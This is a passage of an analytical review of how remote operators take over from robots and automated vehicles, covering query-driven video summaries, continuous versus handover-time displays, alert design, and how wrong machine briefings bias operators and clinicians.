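A 40-minute recording at 15 frames per second contains 36,000 frames. For the general summary, a network trained on people's summaries of other videos scored each frame for importance. The software then made a storyboard from 24 high-scoring frames, skipping any that looked too much like one it had already chosen. It also made a short video by cutting the recording where the picture changed and keeping the highest-scoring pieces that fitted into about six minutes. VideoChat2, a language model that accepts video, then described the short video in about six sentences. It could process only 100 frames, or one for every 3.6 seconds of the short video.

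The importance network doesn't know what the operator is looking for. For the query-driven summary, the operator types a question or a few words, and another network, LanguageBind, converts both the query and the pictures into lists of 768 numbers. It has learned to give similar lists to a picture and a description of the same thing. The software scores each picture by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

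$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{768} q_j\, v_{ij}$$

Here $q$ is the list for the query and $v_i$ is the list for picture $i$. If each list had two numbers instead of 768, a query of (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 with a picture of (0.6, 0.8) and zero with a picture of (−0.6, 0.8).

For a storyboard, the software scores one frame per second and shows four high-scoring frames that differ enough from each other, in chronological order. For a short video, it scores eight-second clips and joins the best six, which gives 48 seconds of video per query. For text, VideoChat2 receives only those clips and the query, and writes a summary about one sentence long. It therefore can't use relevant clips that the search missed.

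This method always returns images because it ranks them without requiring a minimum score. An operator who asks about a fire extinguisher gets four images even if the robot never passed one. From those images alone, the operator can't tell whether the recording contains no extinguisher or the search missed it.

Small changes in wording can also change which images a query finds. According to the project's website, "spot" found pictures of round marks, while "spot robot" found the robot called Spot. Only two of the six queries shown there found the right images.

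### The experiment with 30 people

The recordings came from two kinds of robot on an underground search-and-rescue mission. Each of the 30 participants did four tasks in random order, one with only the raw video and one with each summary format. Half got general summaries and the other half typed their own queries. Each task had three multiple-choice questions about objects, such as how many blue barrels the robot had passed, and three about events, such as whether it had knocked down a door. "Not sure" counted as wrong.

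Katuwandeniya and colleagues published the results as regression coefficients, which convert to these estimates:

| Display | Object questions right | Event questions right | Time for six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw video only | 36% | 51% | 474 s |
| General short video | 29% | 64% | 552 s |
| General storyboard | 50% | 28% | 427 s |
| General text | 14% | 33% | 354 s |
| Query-driven short video | 51% | 82% | 737 s |
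| Query-driven storyboard | 72% | 50% | 612 s |
| Query-driven text | 29% | 56% | 539 s |

Averaged over all formats and questions, people answered correctly 43% of the time with the raw video, 36% with general summaries and 57% with query-driven summaries. The gain from query-driven summaries was statistically significant, but the drop with general summaries was not. Tasks took significantly longer with query-driven summaries than with the raw video, by 156 seconds. They took 29 seconds less with general summaries, but that difference was not significant. General summaries also made people significantly less confident in their answers, which seems reasonable given their low accuracy.

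Averaged over both types of question, people were right 67% of the time with query-driven video, 61% with storyboards and 42% with text, but storyboards were about two minutes faster than video. Katuwandeniya and colleagues call storyboards the most effective format, though the estimates support this only for questions about objects.

The storyboard's weakness is that still images can't show something happening. The general storyboard included a picture of the fallen door, but 12 of the 15 people who saw that storyboard answered "No" or "Not sure" when asked whether the robot had knocked the door down.

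A more basic problem with comparing the formats is that each one always came with the same recording and the same six questions, so difficult questions would lower a format's scores. For example, all 30 people used a short video to count the blue barrels. There were two, but 16 people answered one because the summaries showed only the more obvious barrel. The raw video also had its own recording and questions. The comparison between general and query-driven summaries is more reliable because both groups answered the same questions about the same recordings. In that comparison, typing queries raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

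### Why the time comparison is unfair

In the raw-video task, participants could play the 40-minute recording at two, four or eight times normal speed. At the highest speed, it takes five minutes to watch, so the average participant had time to see all of it and almost three minutes to go back over parts. In the summary tasks, they still had the full recording, but only at normal speed, so ten minutes of viewing would have covered a quarter of it.

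Because the summary tool had no speed control, anyone who wanted to check a summary against the recording had to do it slowly. This probably makes query-driven summaries look slower, and perhaps less accurate, than they would be with fast playback. But it could also make them look faster if the missing control led people to give up on the recording sooner. The experiment can't show how much time summaries add or save when people review the same recording with the same controls.

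The comparison between the two kinds of summary avoids this problem, since neither group could speed up the video. In that comparison, queries added 185 seconds. Part of that was waiting, because even on a powerful graphics processor, a query took an average of 9 seconds to produce a storyboard, 16 for a video and 23 for text. With six queries per task, the waiting would average 96 seconds across the three formats, about half of the added time. People used some of the wait to read the questions or watch the recording, so faster software might not save all of it.

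### Newer systems and longer recordings

Newer systems can search much longer recordings. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024) describes a system that answered questions about 3.3 hours of work by the humanoid robot ARMAR-7. In *Learning to Forget* (2026), Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues extended this to 20.5 hours. In *Learning to Live* (2026), a robot in an office building answered questions about a whole day, such as where somebody's jacket was.

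*Learning to Live* describes software that does much of its processing before anyone asks a question. A language model writes timestamped notes about the camera images. To answer a question, the software searches these notes and returns to the original images when it needs more evidence. This should shorten the wait for an answer, but the software has to select what to record before it receives the operator's question.

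Limited storage makes that decision harder. *Worth Remembering* (2026) describes a memory that stores surprising moments. Bärmann and colleagues use a language model to select relevant details and discard the rest. The model updates its selection rules when users ask about something it has discarded. The method cut the memory's size by 45% without reducing the accuracy of the answers. Either method could lose the shelf robot's earlier mistakes. For example, if the robot had pulled out a lower box without tipping the upper one, its software would have recorded an ordinary successful pick.

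These evaluations measured whether the system's answers were correct, but not whether an operator understood the mission sooner. An operator whose first question fails may also have to start again. *Interactive Episodic Memory with User Feedback* (2026) reports that current video-search models can't use a correction such as "No, I meant before this moment".

### Shopping robots, underwater vehicles and tests of related tools

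Some proposals directly address handing a long episode over to a person, but they haven't been tested on anyone. *Towards Remote Expert Supported Autonomous Assistant Robots in Shopping Environments* (Kleer, Feick and colleagues, 2024) presents a screen designed for a remote expert who takes over from a shop robot when a customer asks something it can't answer. In the paper's example, a customer has spent half an hour choosing clothes and then asks which shoes would go with them. The expert needs to know what the customer chose without asking the customer to repeat it.

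Their software summarizes the conversation without a language model. It keeps the sentences that mention relevant products and turns each into a list of numbers that gives more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the conversation. It then compares these lists in much the same way as LanguageBind's lists are compared, and groups similar sentences. Because the method depends on shared words, a question like "Do you have it in a different size?" causes problems until the software works out what "it" refers to.

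The screen shows the summary alongside the full transcript, a map of the robot's route, and live and past video. A time slider moves the video and transcript to the same moment. In the example, the customer's jacket isn't in the shopping cart, so the expert opens a more detailed summary, jumps to the visit to the jacket section and, if necessary, watches the video. Kleer and colleagues built a prototype and recorded a realistic shopping trip, but left testing to a future field study.

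Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, propose using language models to help operators diagnose faults during sea trials, where communication is slow and several minor faults may overlap. For example, a sonar that measures speed over the seabed may cut out while the acoustic link gets worse and a piece of equipment restarts, and the operator has to work out which changed first. A language model could write a chronology from the logs and alarms and rank the likely causes, while conventional software kept control of the vehicle. The paper presents an argument, with no experiment or working system, but it suggests sensible measures for a future test, including time to diagnosis and operator workload.

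Newer studies that did test people looked at related jobs. In *From Logs to Lessons*, Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues (2026) had eight engineers at Volvo Cars search for real software faults, with a language model's summary of the logs in half of the sessions. When they had the summaries, the engineers reported less frustration but more mental effort and time pressure, and their overall mental load did not fall. They also wanted to refine the summaries as they learned more about the fault. These differences are weak evidence because there were only ten sessions.

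The tool divides a long log into chunks, summarises each separately and then merges the summaries. This could hide a cause whose effect is in another chunk, especially if the cause looked normal. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, finds that the most effective systems group the entries and pick out the evidence before writing the summary.

In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) tested a visual summary of many short robot runs. Their software groups similar moments from different runs, and a vision-language model captions each group. The resulting diagram shows which behaviours tended to lead to success or failure. Clicking a behaviour plays the videos of it from the moment it began.

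Eighteen people used the diagram for one set of 60 runs and a video browser for another, then decided what extra training examples the robot needed. On a 0 to 100 scale, they rated time pressure at about 39 with the diagram and 65 with the videos, and effort at 38 and 61. When they could choose a display for a third set, 16 picked the diagram. Their decisions were about equally good with either display.

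Bauer and colleagues describe the diagram as faster, but they report how rushed participants felt rather than how long they took. In one of the three robot tasks, none of the available choices significantly affected the robot's performance, so a poor decision would barely have changed the results. The participants also had no robot waiting for them.

### When to ask, and how to check the answer

In the experiment by Katuwandeniya's team, people got about 2.6 of six questions right with the raw video and 3.4 with query-driven summaries. The extra 0.8 of an answer cost 156 seconds:

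$$\frac{156}{0.8} = 195 \text{ seconds per extra correct answer}$$

This estimate is rough because the speed controls were unequal and the questions differed. It suggests that asking is worthwhile when a wrong answer would do more harm than a delay of about three minutes. A rescue team that might leave a survivor behind should ask. But query-driven tasks took 105 seconds per question, and by the earlier rough estimate the shelf operator could find the fault unaided in 40 seconds. While the robot is still holding two boxes at an angle, the operator should look at the boxes, and can ask about the rest of the shift once they are safe.

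A typed question is also most useful when the operator can name what they are looking for, such as "two flat boxes, one on top of the other". With a question like "Did anything go wrong?", the software has nothing specific to match and may only be able to return a general summary.

Operators need a way to check any answer they get. Participants liked text least, mainly because it gave them no evidence. When one person asked how many fire extinguishers and drills were in the video, VideoChat2 answered that there were "a total of two fire extinguishers and drills". The participant took this to mean two of each, but there were more than two extinguishers. Pictures of the extinguishers would have given the participant a chance to notice the mistake.

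People also did not make full use of the correct answers in the summaries. In an error analysis on the project's website, Katuwandeniya and colleagues judged that the summaries gave the right answer 63% of the time, but the people using them were right only 46.5% of the time. The real gap may be smaller, because the analysis treated an object's absence from the images as an answer of "none", which participants could confirm only by going through the full recording at normal speed.

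The experiment didn't test text with links to the images behind it, so it can't show how much of text's poor result came from the lack of evidence and how much from VideoChat2's mistakes. Links would still be useful in practice because they take the operator straight to the few seconds that matter in a 40-minute recording. *An Empirical study on LLM-based Log Retrieval for Software Engineering Metadata Management* (2025) makes a similar recommendation for searching driving logs, where developers can use video frames to judge whether the software found the right scene. When a vehicle can't send images, as may happen underwater, the link can lead to a log entry. The Volvo tool's summaries already give the numbers of the messages they describe.

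A link for an event should open a clip that starts shortly before the event, since people who saw a still image of the fallen door mostly couldn't tell what had happened to it. A negative answer has no image to link to, so the software should at least list which parts of the recording it searched. If the shelf operator asked about earlier mistakes, a useful reply would be "The hands may have taken a lower box at 10:14 and 10:31", with each time linked to a clip that starts just before the grip.

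## Continuous display or information at the moment of handover

Most of the displays described so far could run all the time or appear only when a robot needs help. The shelf robot's label "Holding upper box" could stay on the operator's screen for the whole shift or appear only with the alert. The better choice depends largely on what the operator was doing before the robot stopped. Researchers have seldom tested the timing by itself, because most experiments also changed what people saw or added a sound.

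### Watching one robot, watching many, or being called in

Some operators watch a single robot continuously, while others divide their attention between several. Others do unrelated work until a request arrives, so they have no memory of what the robot was doing. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, make a similar distinction between continuous monitoring and management by exception, in which operators respond to alerts. These operators can use different information at each stage:

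| Operator | Before the request | At the request | After connecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches one robot | Planned movements, object labels, rising uncertainty | What changed and who now has control | Readings the video doesn't show, such as force |
| Watches many | One status per robot, and a warning if one may stop | Which robot stopped and why | Its last few seconds, which the operator probably missed |
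| Called in | A warning to set other work aside | Which robot, the problem and what is unsafe to do | Live video, the likely cause and a replay |

An operator who watched only the shelf robot might see its hands close on the lower box. In the earlier event list, the pull began two seconds later, which leaves just enough time to press a stop button. An operator with ten robots would probably be looking at a different robot.

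Zhou and colleagues built a tool that records where operators look and helps them explain afterwards why their gaze moved. Even with only two robots, the tool shows six video streams, because each robot has three cameras. Gaze patterns varied between participants, so a layout that keeps one operator's attention on the right robot may not work for another.

### The case for continuous display

An operator with a continuous display already knows where the robot is and what it was trying to do. They have also seen it work normally, which makes an odd movement easier to notice, and they can step in before anything fails. However, they must watch for hours when nothing goes wrong, and they may be tempted to interfere with a robot that would have recovered by itself.

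Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied that temptation with 27 people who supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Participants saw a map, the robot's planned path, its camera feeds and its status. They could send the robot new points to drive to once in each of four runs. The team had recorded the robot's actions in advance, so everyone saw the same problems develop.

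The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants. But the robot explored only about as much ground with the novices' help as it did alone, while it explored more with help from the other two groups. In one of the four runs, the robot did better alone than with human help. Novices were about as confident as experienced operators, at 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, although only 19 people answered that question.

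To intervene usefully, the operator therefore has to know what the robot can recover from as well as what it is doing. The differences between groups may be less certain than they look, because the analysis seems to treat each person's four interventions as if they came from four different people. All participants had the same display, so the study compares levels of experience and does not test when to deliver information.

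Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, did compare displays. They analysed results from 14 people who each took a real robot through a mock disaster site in two five-minute runs. The robot could follow a route by itself, or the participant could steer it. Participants had to keep judging whether pairs of 3D shapes were identical or mirror images, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time.

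In one run, the screen also showed three scores from 0 to 1, for radiation, noise in the robot's laser scanner and signs of human activity. With the scores, participants switched control modes faster when the situation changed, and they reported less workload. They did not find significantly more victims or finish the route significantly more often.

This experiment changed the content and the alerts together. A warning sounded whenever a score rose, and participants had learned in training to consider steering the robot themselves when that happened. The sound alone might have produced the faster switching. It also delayed some participants, who waited for the three-second warning to finish before they acted. The researchers tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests, and neither the speed result (p = .040) nor the workload result (p = .007) would remain significant after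 a strict correction.

### The case for waiting until the handover

Delivering information at the handover lets operators do other work until a robot needs them. It also lets the software select what is relevant to the failure and leave out a morning of successful picks. But operators then have to read the information when they have the least time, and the software may select the wrong thing. The shelf robot's software would probably send the force reading, because the force limit stopped the arms.

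Some specialists in remote operation think explanations belong at the handover. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, nine experts rated 57 display elements at each phase of a takeover, from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). These are some average ratings from the five who considered remote driving:

| Element | Vehicle driving itself | Handover to the operator | Operator driving |
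|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle's predicted path | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Explanation | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Confidence score | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

The usefulness ratings for explanations and confidence scores peaked at the handover and then fell to the lowest in the table, presumably because a driver who has taken over no longer depends on the automation's reasons. However, the four experts who considered remote assistance, where the vehicle still drives itself, rated explanations at 0.50 and confidence at 0.75 in every phase. These ratings are the opinions of very small groups, and nobody measured whether following them would help.

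Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested a workplace for operators who respond to requests. A new request appears as a short entry with the vehicle's ID, problem and location. When the operator accepts it, the screens add live video, a map, the vehicle's technical state and a suggested action, such as setting waypoints.

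The 34 participants had the engineering qualifications that German law requires for this job. They dealt with a closed road, a parked vehicle blocking the lane, and a puddle that the vehicle had taken for an obstacle. They took about 6 to 8 seconds on average to accept a request, and another 29 to 54 seconds to resolve it.

In some runs, participants also had to compare each number they heard with an earlier one. They took 6.8 seconds longer to resolve a request with the harder version of this task than with the easier one. Neither version's times differed significantly from those in runs without the task, but participants always did those runs first, so practice may have hidden some of the slowdown.

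The times show that people can deal with a familiar problem in under a minute when they get most of the information after accepting. The experimenter had already walked participants through all three scenarios, though, so they only had to recognise each one. The study also had no other display for comparison.

### What a help request should contain

In Jiang's study, most participants said they would rather have the robot ask for help than decide for themselves when to step in, and this preference was strongest among novices. All but two said they would help if asked, and those two had no preference. These answers came from a questionnaire, and the simulated robot never asked for help, so the study can't show whether requests would have improved the novices' timing.

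In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to plan how two robots should collect trash from several rooms. When an action fails, the model can retry or send a remote operator a written request for help. The operator fixes the problem by steering the robot and describes the result in ordinary language, and the model uses that description to update its plan.

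One example request reads, "The target object could not be found, so please grasp it instead." It includes a symptom and an instruction but no cause. That may be enough when an object has fallen off a table, since an operator can look around for it. At the shelf, the equivalent request would be "The box did not come out, so please pull it", and an operator who followed it would bring both boxes down.

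The system made more progress than robots working without help. But the experiment compared amounts of human involvement, so it provides no evidence about how to word a request or when to send one.

### Explanations before and after a car acts

Studies of drivers come closer to testing timing, although the best known tested only content. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a simulator that braked automatically for sudden obstacles. Just before it braked, a voice told one group how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), a second group why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third group both. A fourth group heard nothing.

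Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 for those who heard both messages. This was the only one of six safety measures that differed significantly. The combined message also made drivers feel worse, which Koo and colleagues attributed to drivers having too much to process at once.

Every message came before the braking, so the result is about what to say when there is hardly any time. "Car is braking" tells drivers something they are about to feel anyway. An alert that says only "Arms stopped" would likewise tell the shelf operator something they can already see.

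*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) varied when a simulated automated car explained its actions. Each of the 32 participants rode in the car under four conditions: it gave no explanation, explained an action beforehand, explained it afterwards, or explained it beforehand and waited for approval. Explanations given beforehand were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, with no difference in anxiety or mental workload.

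The comparison of explanations given before and after the car acts is the clearest test of timing in this section. The approval condition also changed the participant's role, so it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. In DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*, co-author Lionel Robert says that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much".

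That result may not apply to briefings, even though they nearly always arrive after a failure. The car in this study handled all the driving, so participants had nothing left to decide once it had acted, but an operator called to a stopped robot still has to choose what to do. Du and colleagues also measured trust and preference, and a briefing could help the operator find the fault without changing either.

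They cite a 2018 study by Körber and colleagues that is closer to a takeover. In that study, explanations given after a takeover request did not significantly raise trust, but participants felt they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. This is weaker evidence of understanding than a correct explanation from the participants would be.

### Warning an operator before an interruption

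An operator may also benefit from a warning that contains no explanation. Labonté, Tremblay and Vachon (2016), in *Effects of a Warning on Interruption Recovery in Dynamic Settings*, note that most tools for resuming an interrupted task operate after the interruption. A warning beforehand gives people a chance to memorize the current scene or finish a step.

Warnings before an interruption had often helped in static tasks, where nothing changes while the person is away. Existing theories did not clearly predict whether they would also help in a changing scene, according to *Forewarning interruptions in dynamic settings* (2019), which tested this. Scientifique en chef du Québec's *Solutions for effective task resumption*, which describes Vachon's research, reports a benefit. The benefit is probably only partial, and people may overestimate it.

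These experiments test whether a warning helps people return to a task they have left. They don't compare giving the same account of the situation at two different times. An operator watching several robots is in much the same position as the participants when one robot's request takes them away from the others. A few seconds' notice would let the operator check that the other robots are safe to leave. An operator called in from other work has never seen the robot's scene, so the warning can only help them put that work aside.

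Some takeovers are easy to predict, such as when a vehicle approaches road works that its software can't handle. For unexpected failures, any warning depends on a failure detector, and the detectors described earlier often raise the alarm too late. If the software's confidence had been low when the shelf robot chose its box, a warning then would have come eight seconds before the stop, which is roughly how long Schrank's participants took just to accept a request.

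### An alert that reduced interventions

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested an alert on people watching several vehicles at once. The 24 participants monitored three, five, seven and nine simulated automated vehicles, spending 15 minutes on each number. They had to spot any that were stuck and hand them to another operator. Each vehicle had a video feed, a text message giving its reason for stopping, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, and a coloured border that normally turned amber after it had been stopped for ten seconds.

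In each session, the researchers left out the amber alert for one vehicle's last stop, which lasted much longer than ten seconds. Half of these stops were designed to need help. People intervened significantly more often when the alert was missing, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected people to miss more of the stops that needed help. The alert had therefore reduced both unnecessary and necessary interventions.

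Bogg and Birrell suggest that the alert reassured people that the vehicle was "aware" of its situation. The instructions support this, because they described amber as a stop that was probably temporary and green as "not stopped". If the border stayed green while the vehicle stood still for most of a minute, the vehicle would have seemed not to have detected its own stop, which is a sensible reason to intervene.

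The experiment therefore tested what happens when an expected alert fails to appear. A display designed without such alerts might not have the same effect. The alert was missing only at a vehicle's last stop, so the stop's position in the session may also have contributed. The experiment changed whether the alert appeared and kept the rest of the display the same, but it didn't compare an early alert with a late one.

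The text messages seem to have mattered more than the border. When a message asked for help, participants intervened 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they left the vehicle alone 94% of the time. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting on or off. Participants couldn't see whether boarding was progressing, and some suggested a camera inside the vehicle or update messages.

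Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when a vehicle is working as expected and no message when it is unsure. This seems risky, because a lost connection also produces no message. A message such as "Not sure why traffic has stopped" would be more useful to an operator than silence.

### The attention cost of ten robots

A rough sum shows how quickly continuous watching becomes expensive. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose an operator has ten robots, each of which fails once every ten hours, so that the fleet has about one failure an hour. The operator looks at each robot's full display for three seconds every minute:

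$$10 \times 3 \times 60 = 1800 \text{ seconds per hour}$$

That is half the operator's time. In return, when the one failure comes, the operator saves at most the 40-second search assumed earlier.

The operator might also prevent the failure. At the shelf, the time to intervene was the two seconds between the grip and the pull. An operator who looked for three seconds each minute would see part of that interval in about $(3+2)/60$ of failures, or one in twelve. If every such look prevented a ten-minute clean-up, early intervention would save an average of 50 seconds per failure, bringing the total benefit to 90 seconds for 1,800 seconds of watching.

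This comparison depends on how often each robot fails but not on the size of the fleet, because watching time and failures both grow with the number of robots. By these numbers, watching would save as much time as it takes if each robot failed twice an hour, but ten such robots would need help every three minutes, which is probably too much for one person.

A simple status light takes much less time to monitor. If each check takes 0.3 seconds, checking ten lights once a minute takes 180 seconds an hour, or 5% of the operator's time. An alert that calls the operator when something happens takes even less time, provided that most alerts are real.

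The calculation counts all watching as lost time, which is wrong for an operator with nothing else to do. It also values a prevented failure at only ten minutes. If a failure could injure someone, it might be worth having an operator watch one robot continuously, however rarely it fails.

### A layered display

A layered design shows a little information all the time, adds one line at the handover and keeps the rest available on request. For the shelf robot, it might look like this:

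| Layer | When it appears | Content |
|---|---|---|
| State | Always | "Working" or "Stopped 12 s", with the time of the last update |
| One line | At the request | "Stopped while pulling. Don't open the hands. Check which box they are on." |
| Details | When the operator asks | The image at "grip closed", the replay, force readings and the log |

The time of the last update lets the operator tell a healthy robot from a frozen screen. The middle layer has to include the safety warning, because an operator who is sure that the box has snagged has no reason to open the details. It should also link straight to the image of the grip, since even deciding whether to look at an aid takes effort, as Hodgetts and colleagues suggested. (Whether the operator should see the line before or after the live picture is a separate problem, because an early explanation can bias what they see.)

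There is only limited evidence that layering saves time. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* tested a simple version with 36 people, who guided a vehicle through a street by clicking on photographs. One display always showed everything. The other showed fewer items while the vehicle drove itself and added the rest when the vehicle needed help. People averaged 64.8 seconds with the changing display and 76.7 seconds with the constant one, and rated the changing display easier to use.

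But everyone used the constant display first and then repeated the same scene with the other display. The two displays were also identical while people were guiding the vehicle, so practice is the most likely reason for the faster times with the second display. A third of participants said they saw no difference between the two.

The layers can also open differently for different operators. For an operator called in from other work, the image of the grip should probably open with the request, because they have no earlier picture to compare with the live one. An operator who was watching only the shelf robot might need just "Force limit reached", if they were looking when the hands closed.

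## Anchoring and narrowed attention caused by briefings

An operator in a hurry may read only the one line that comes with the request, so a mistake there matters more than a mistake in the details. Suppose the shelf robot's line is "Grip slipped. Take a new hold." The operator looks at the video, sees the upper box lying at an angle and assumes the slip tilted it. The video also shows that one box is resting on the other, but the operator opens the robot's hands anyway and both boxes fall.

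This is anchoring, because the operator has interpreted the picture to fit the briefing. In *attentional tunnelling*, by contrast, the operator zooms in on the robot's fingertips to look for the slip and misses the upper box starting to slide. They would have understood the movement at once if they had seen it.

A briefing can anchor an operator on the wrong cause only if it is wrong or incomplete, but even an accurate display can cause tunnelling. The two problems also need different remedies. A prompt to look at the upper box would help an operator who was staring at the fingertips, but not one who had already looked at the box and misread it.

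Most experiments don't separate these mechanisms. They measure how often people accept wrong advice from a machine, which researchers call *automation bias*. People may accept it because it affected how they interpreted what they saw, because they didn't look for themselves, or because they trusted the machine more than their own judgment.

### Wrong explanations from robots and cars

No experiment seems to have given remote operators a false briefing at takeover and counted their wrong diagnoses. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), which studies language-model explanations of software agents, assumes that a well-formed but wrong account misleads operators who read it. The paper acknowledges that older research makes this plausible but does not establish it, and suggests that a study with even ten participants would be a useful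 start.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a guide robot pointed one way and the crowd went another. Participants followed the robot more often when it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. Like the other closely related robot studies, this one did not measure whether briefings cause anchoring or narrowed attention.

Errors in a car's explanations had the opposite effect in a simulated driving study with 232 people, making them less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in its driving. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) and the dissertation *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) both report the study. Ratings fell further when the explanation was wrong about both the car's action and the reason for it than when only the reason was wrong. These results are based on ratings rather than takeovers. People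 can also often see for themselves that a car isn't doing what its explanation describes, whereas a false cause that fits what they see, like the slipped grip, is harder to catch.

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), participants diagnosed six simulated robot failures without help and then twelve more, for which most groups received a hand-written explanation. Researchers could use this design to test anchoring properly by making some of the explanations false. In the related *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), people chose better recoveries when given explanations that included the context of the failure than when given no explanation.

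### A fault-finding aid that was wrong once

The closest tested case is a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to find faults in its oxygen and nitrogen supply. When an alarm went off, they had to identify the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen worked unaided, and the other 42 had an aid that diagnosed the fault. For some of them, the aid also listed or carried out the next steps. It was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

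Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid (43%) followed it, although the experimenters had warned them that it was imperfect and told them to check. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

When the aid was right, participants who had it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91% for those without it. They were also faster, taking 21 to 29 seconds on average.

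Of the 18 participants who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was false. The software recorded this because participants had to click on a reading to see it. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas the participants who caught the error slowed down.

In a second experiment, the simulation stopped right after the decision, and the 88 students had to report what they had seen. Eleven had followed a false diagnosis. Five of these had opened all the necessary readings, but four of the five couldn't report them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the false diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower.

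Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and attribute it to inattention. Anchoring would explain the three false memories at least as well, though these participants may have guessed from the diagnosis when asked.

Applying the 43% to robot takeovers would be a guess. The students knew their system well, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid, whereas the shelf operator may have a poor view of an unfamiliar robot. But the students also had two other tasks, and a tilted box is easier to notice than a low number. The rate is similar, though, to that of people who saw no reasons in the RoboLeader experiment.

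### AI advice to doctors

Recent experiments with AI advice come mostly from medicine, and their estimates vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice about 7% of the time. A countdown did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors worse, because their answers moved closer to the AI's wrong output.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

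The gap may exist partly because the pathologists' 7% counts only people who had already reached the right answer themselves. Another pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations, but that percentage includes cases where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone.

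*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, gave physicians optional access to ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, these physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. The newsletter also gives the gap as 14 points, although these scores differ by 11.6. Both groups had access to advice, so the trial doesn't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

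Some results are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that detected no sign in specialists' notes that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. The analysis compared notes written with and without the chatbot, so it doesn't show how specialists respond to a wrong assessment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, which is closer to a trained operator's position.

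### Handovers that pass on a wrong diagnosis

In a hospital handover, as in a robot takeover, someone may pass on a suspected cause just before another person takes charge. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, tested the effect of a suggested diagnosis on 156 medical students and 44 physicians. Each examined a mannequin simulating a patient with a heart attack, which answered questions through a speaker. The patient said his family doctor had sent him in with an emergency, a heart attack, or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The only other difference was that participants who heard the wrong diagnosis had five minutes instead of four.

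| Share who diagnosed the heart attack | No diagnosis passed on | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 92% | 94% | 27% |
| Physicians | 95% | Not tested | 65% |

Most of the students who heard the wrong diagnosis repeated it, as did six of the 23 physicians. Students who heard the wrong diagnosis asked as many questions as those who heard none, but typically only one of their questions tested for an embolism. Students who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to get the right answer. Those who knew that these are typical signs of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about them.

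Routine practice seems to have protected the physicians. Of the 23 who heard the wrong diagnosis, 21 either identified the heart attack or ordered an electrocardiogram, which would probably have revealed it. Robot operators could likewise always check which object the hands are touching, whatever cause the briefing gives. This is an inference from medicine that nobody seems to have tested at a takeover.

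A misleading handover doesn't always delay the person taking over. In *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, a misleadingly framed handover made no difference to how long medical officers took to find the right diagnosis in a simulated emergency during an anaesthetic.

### Comparing briefings with unaided guesses

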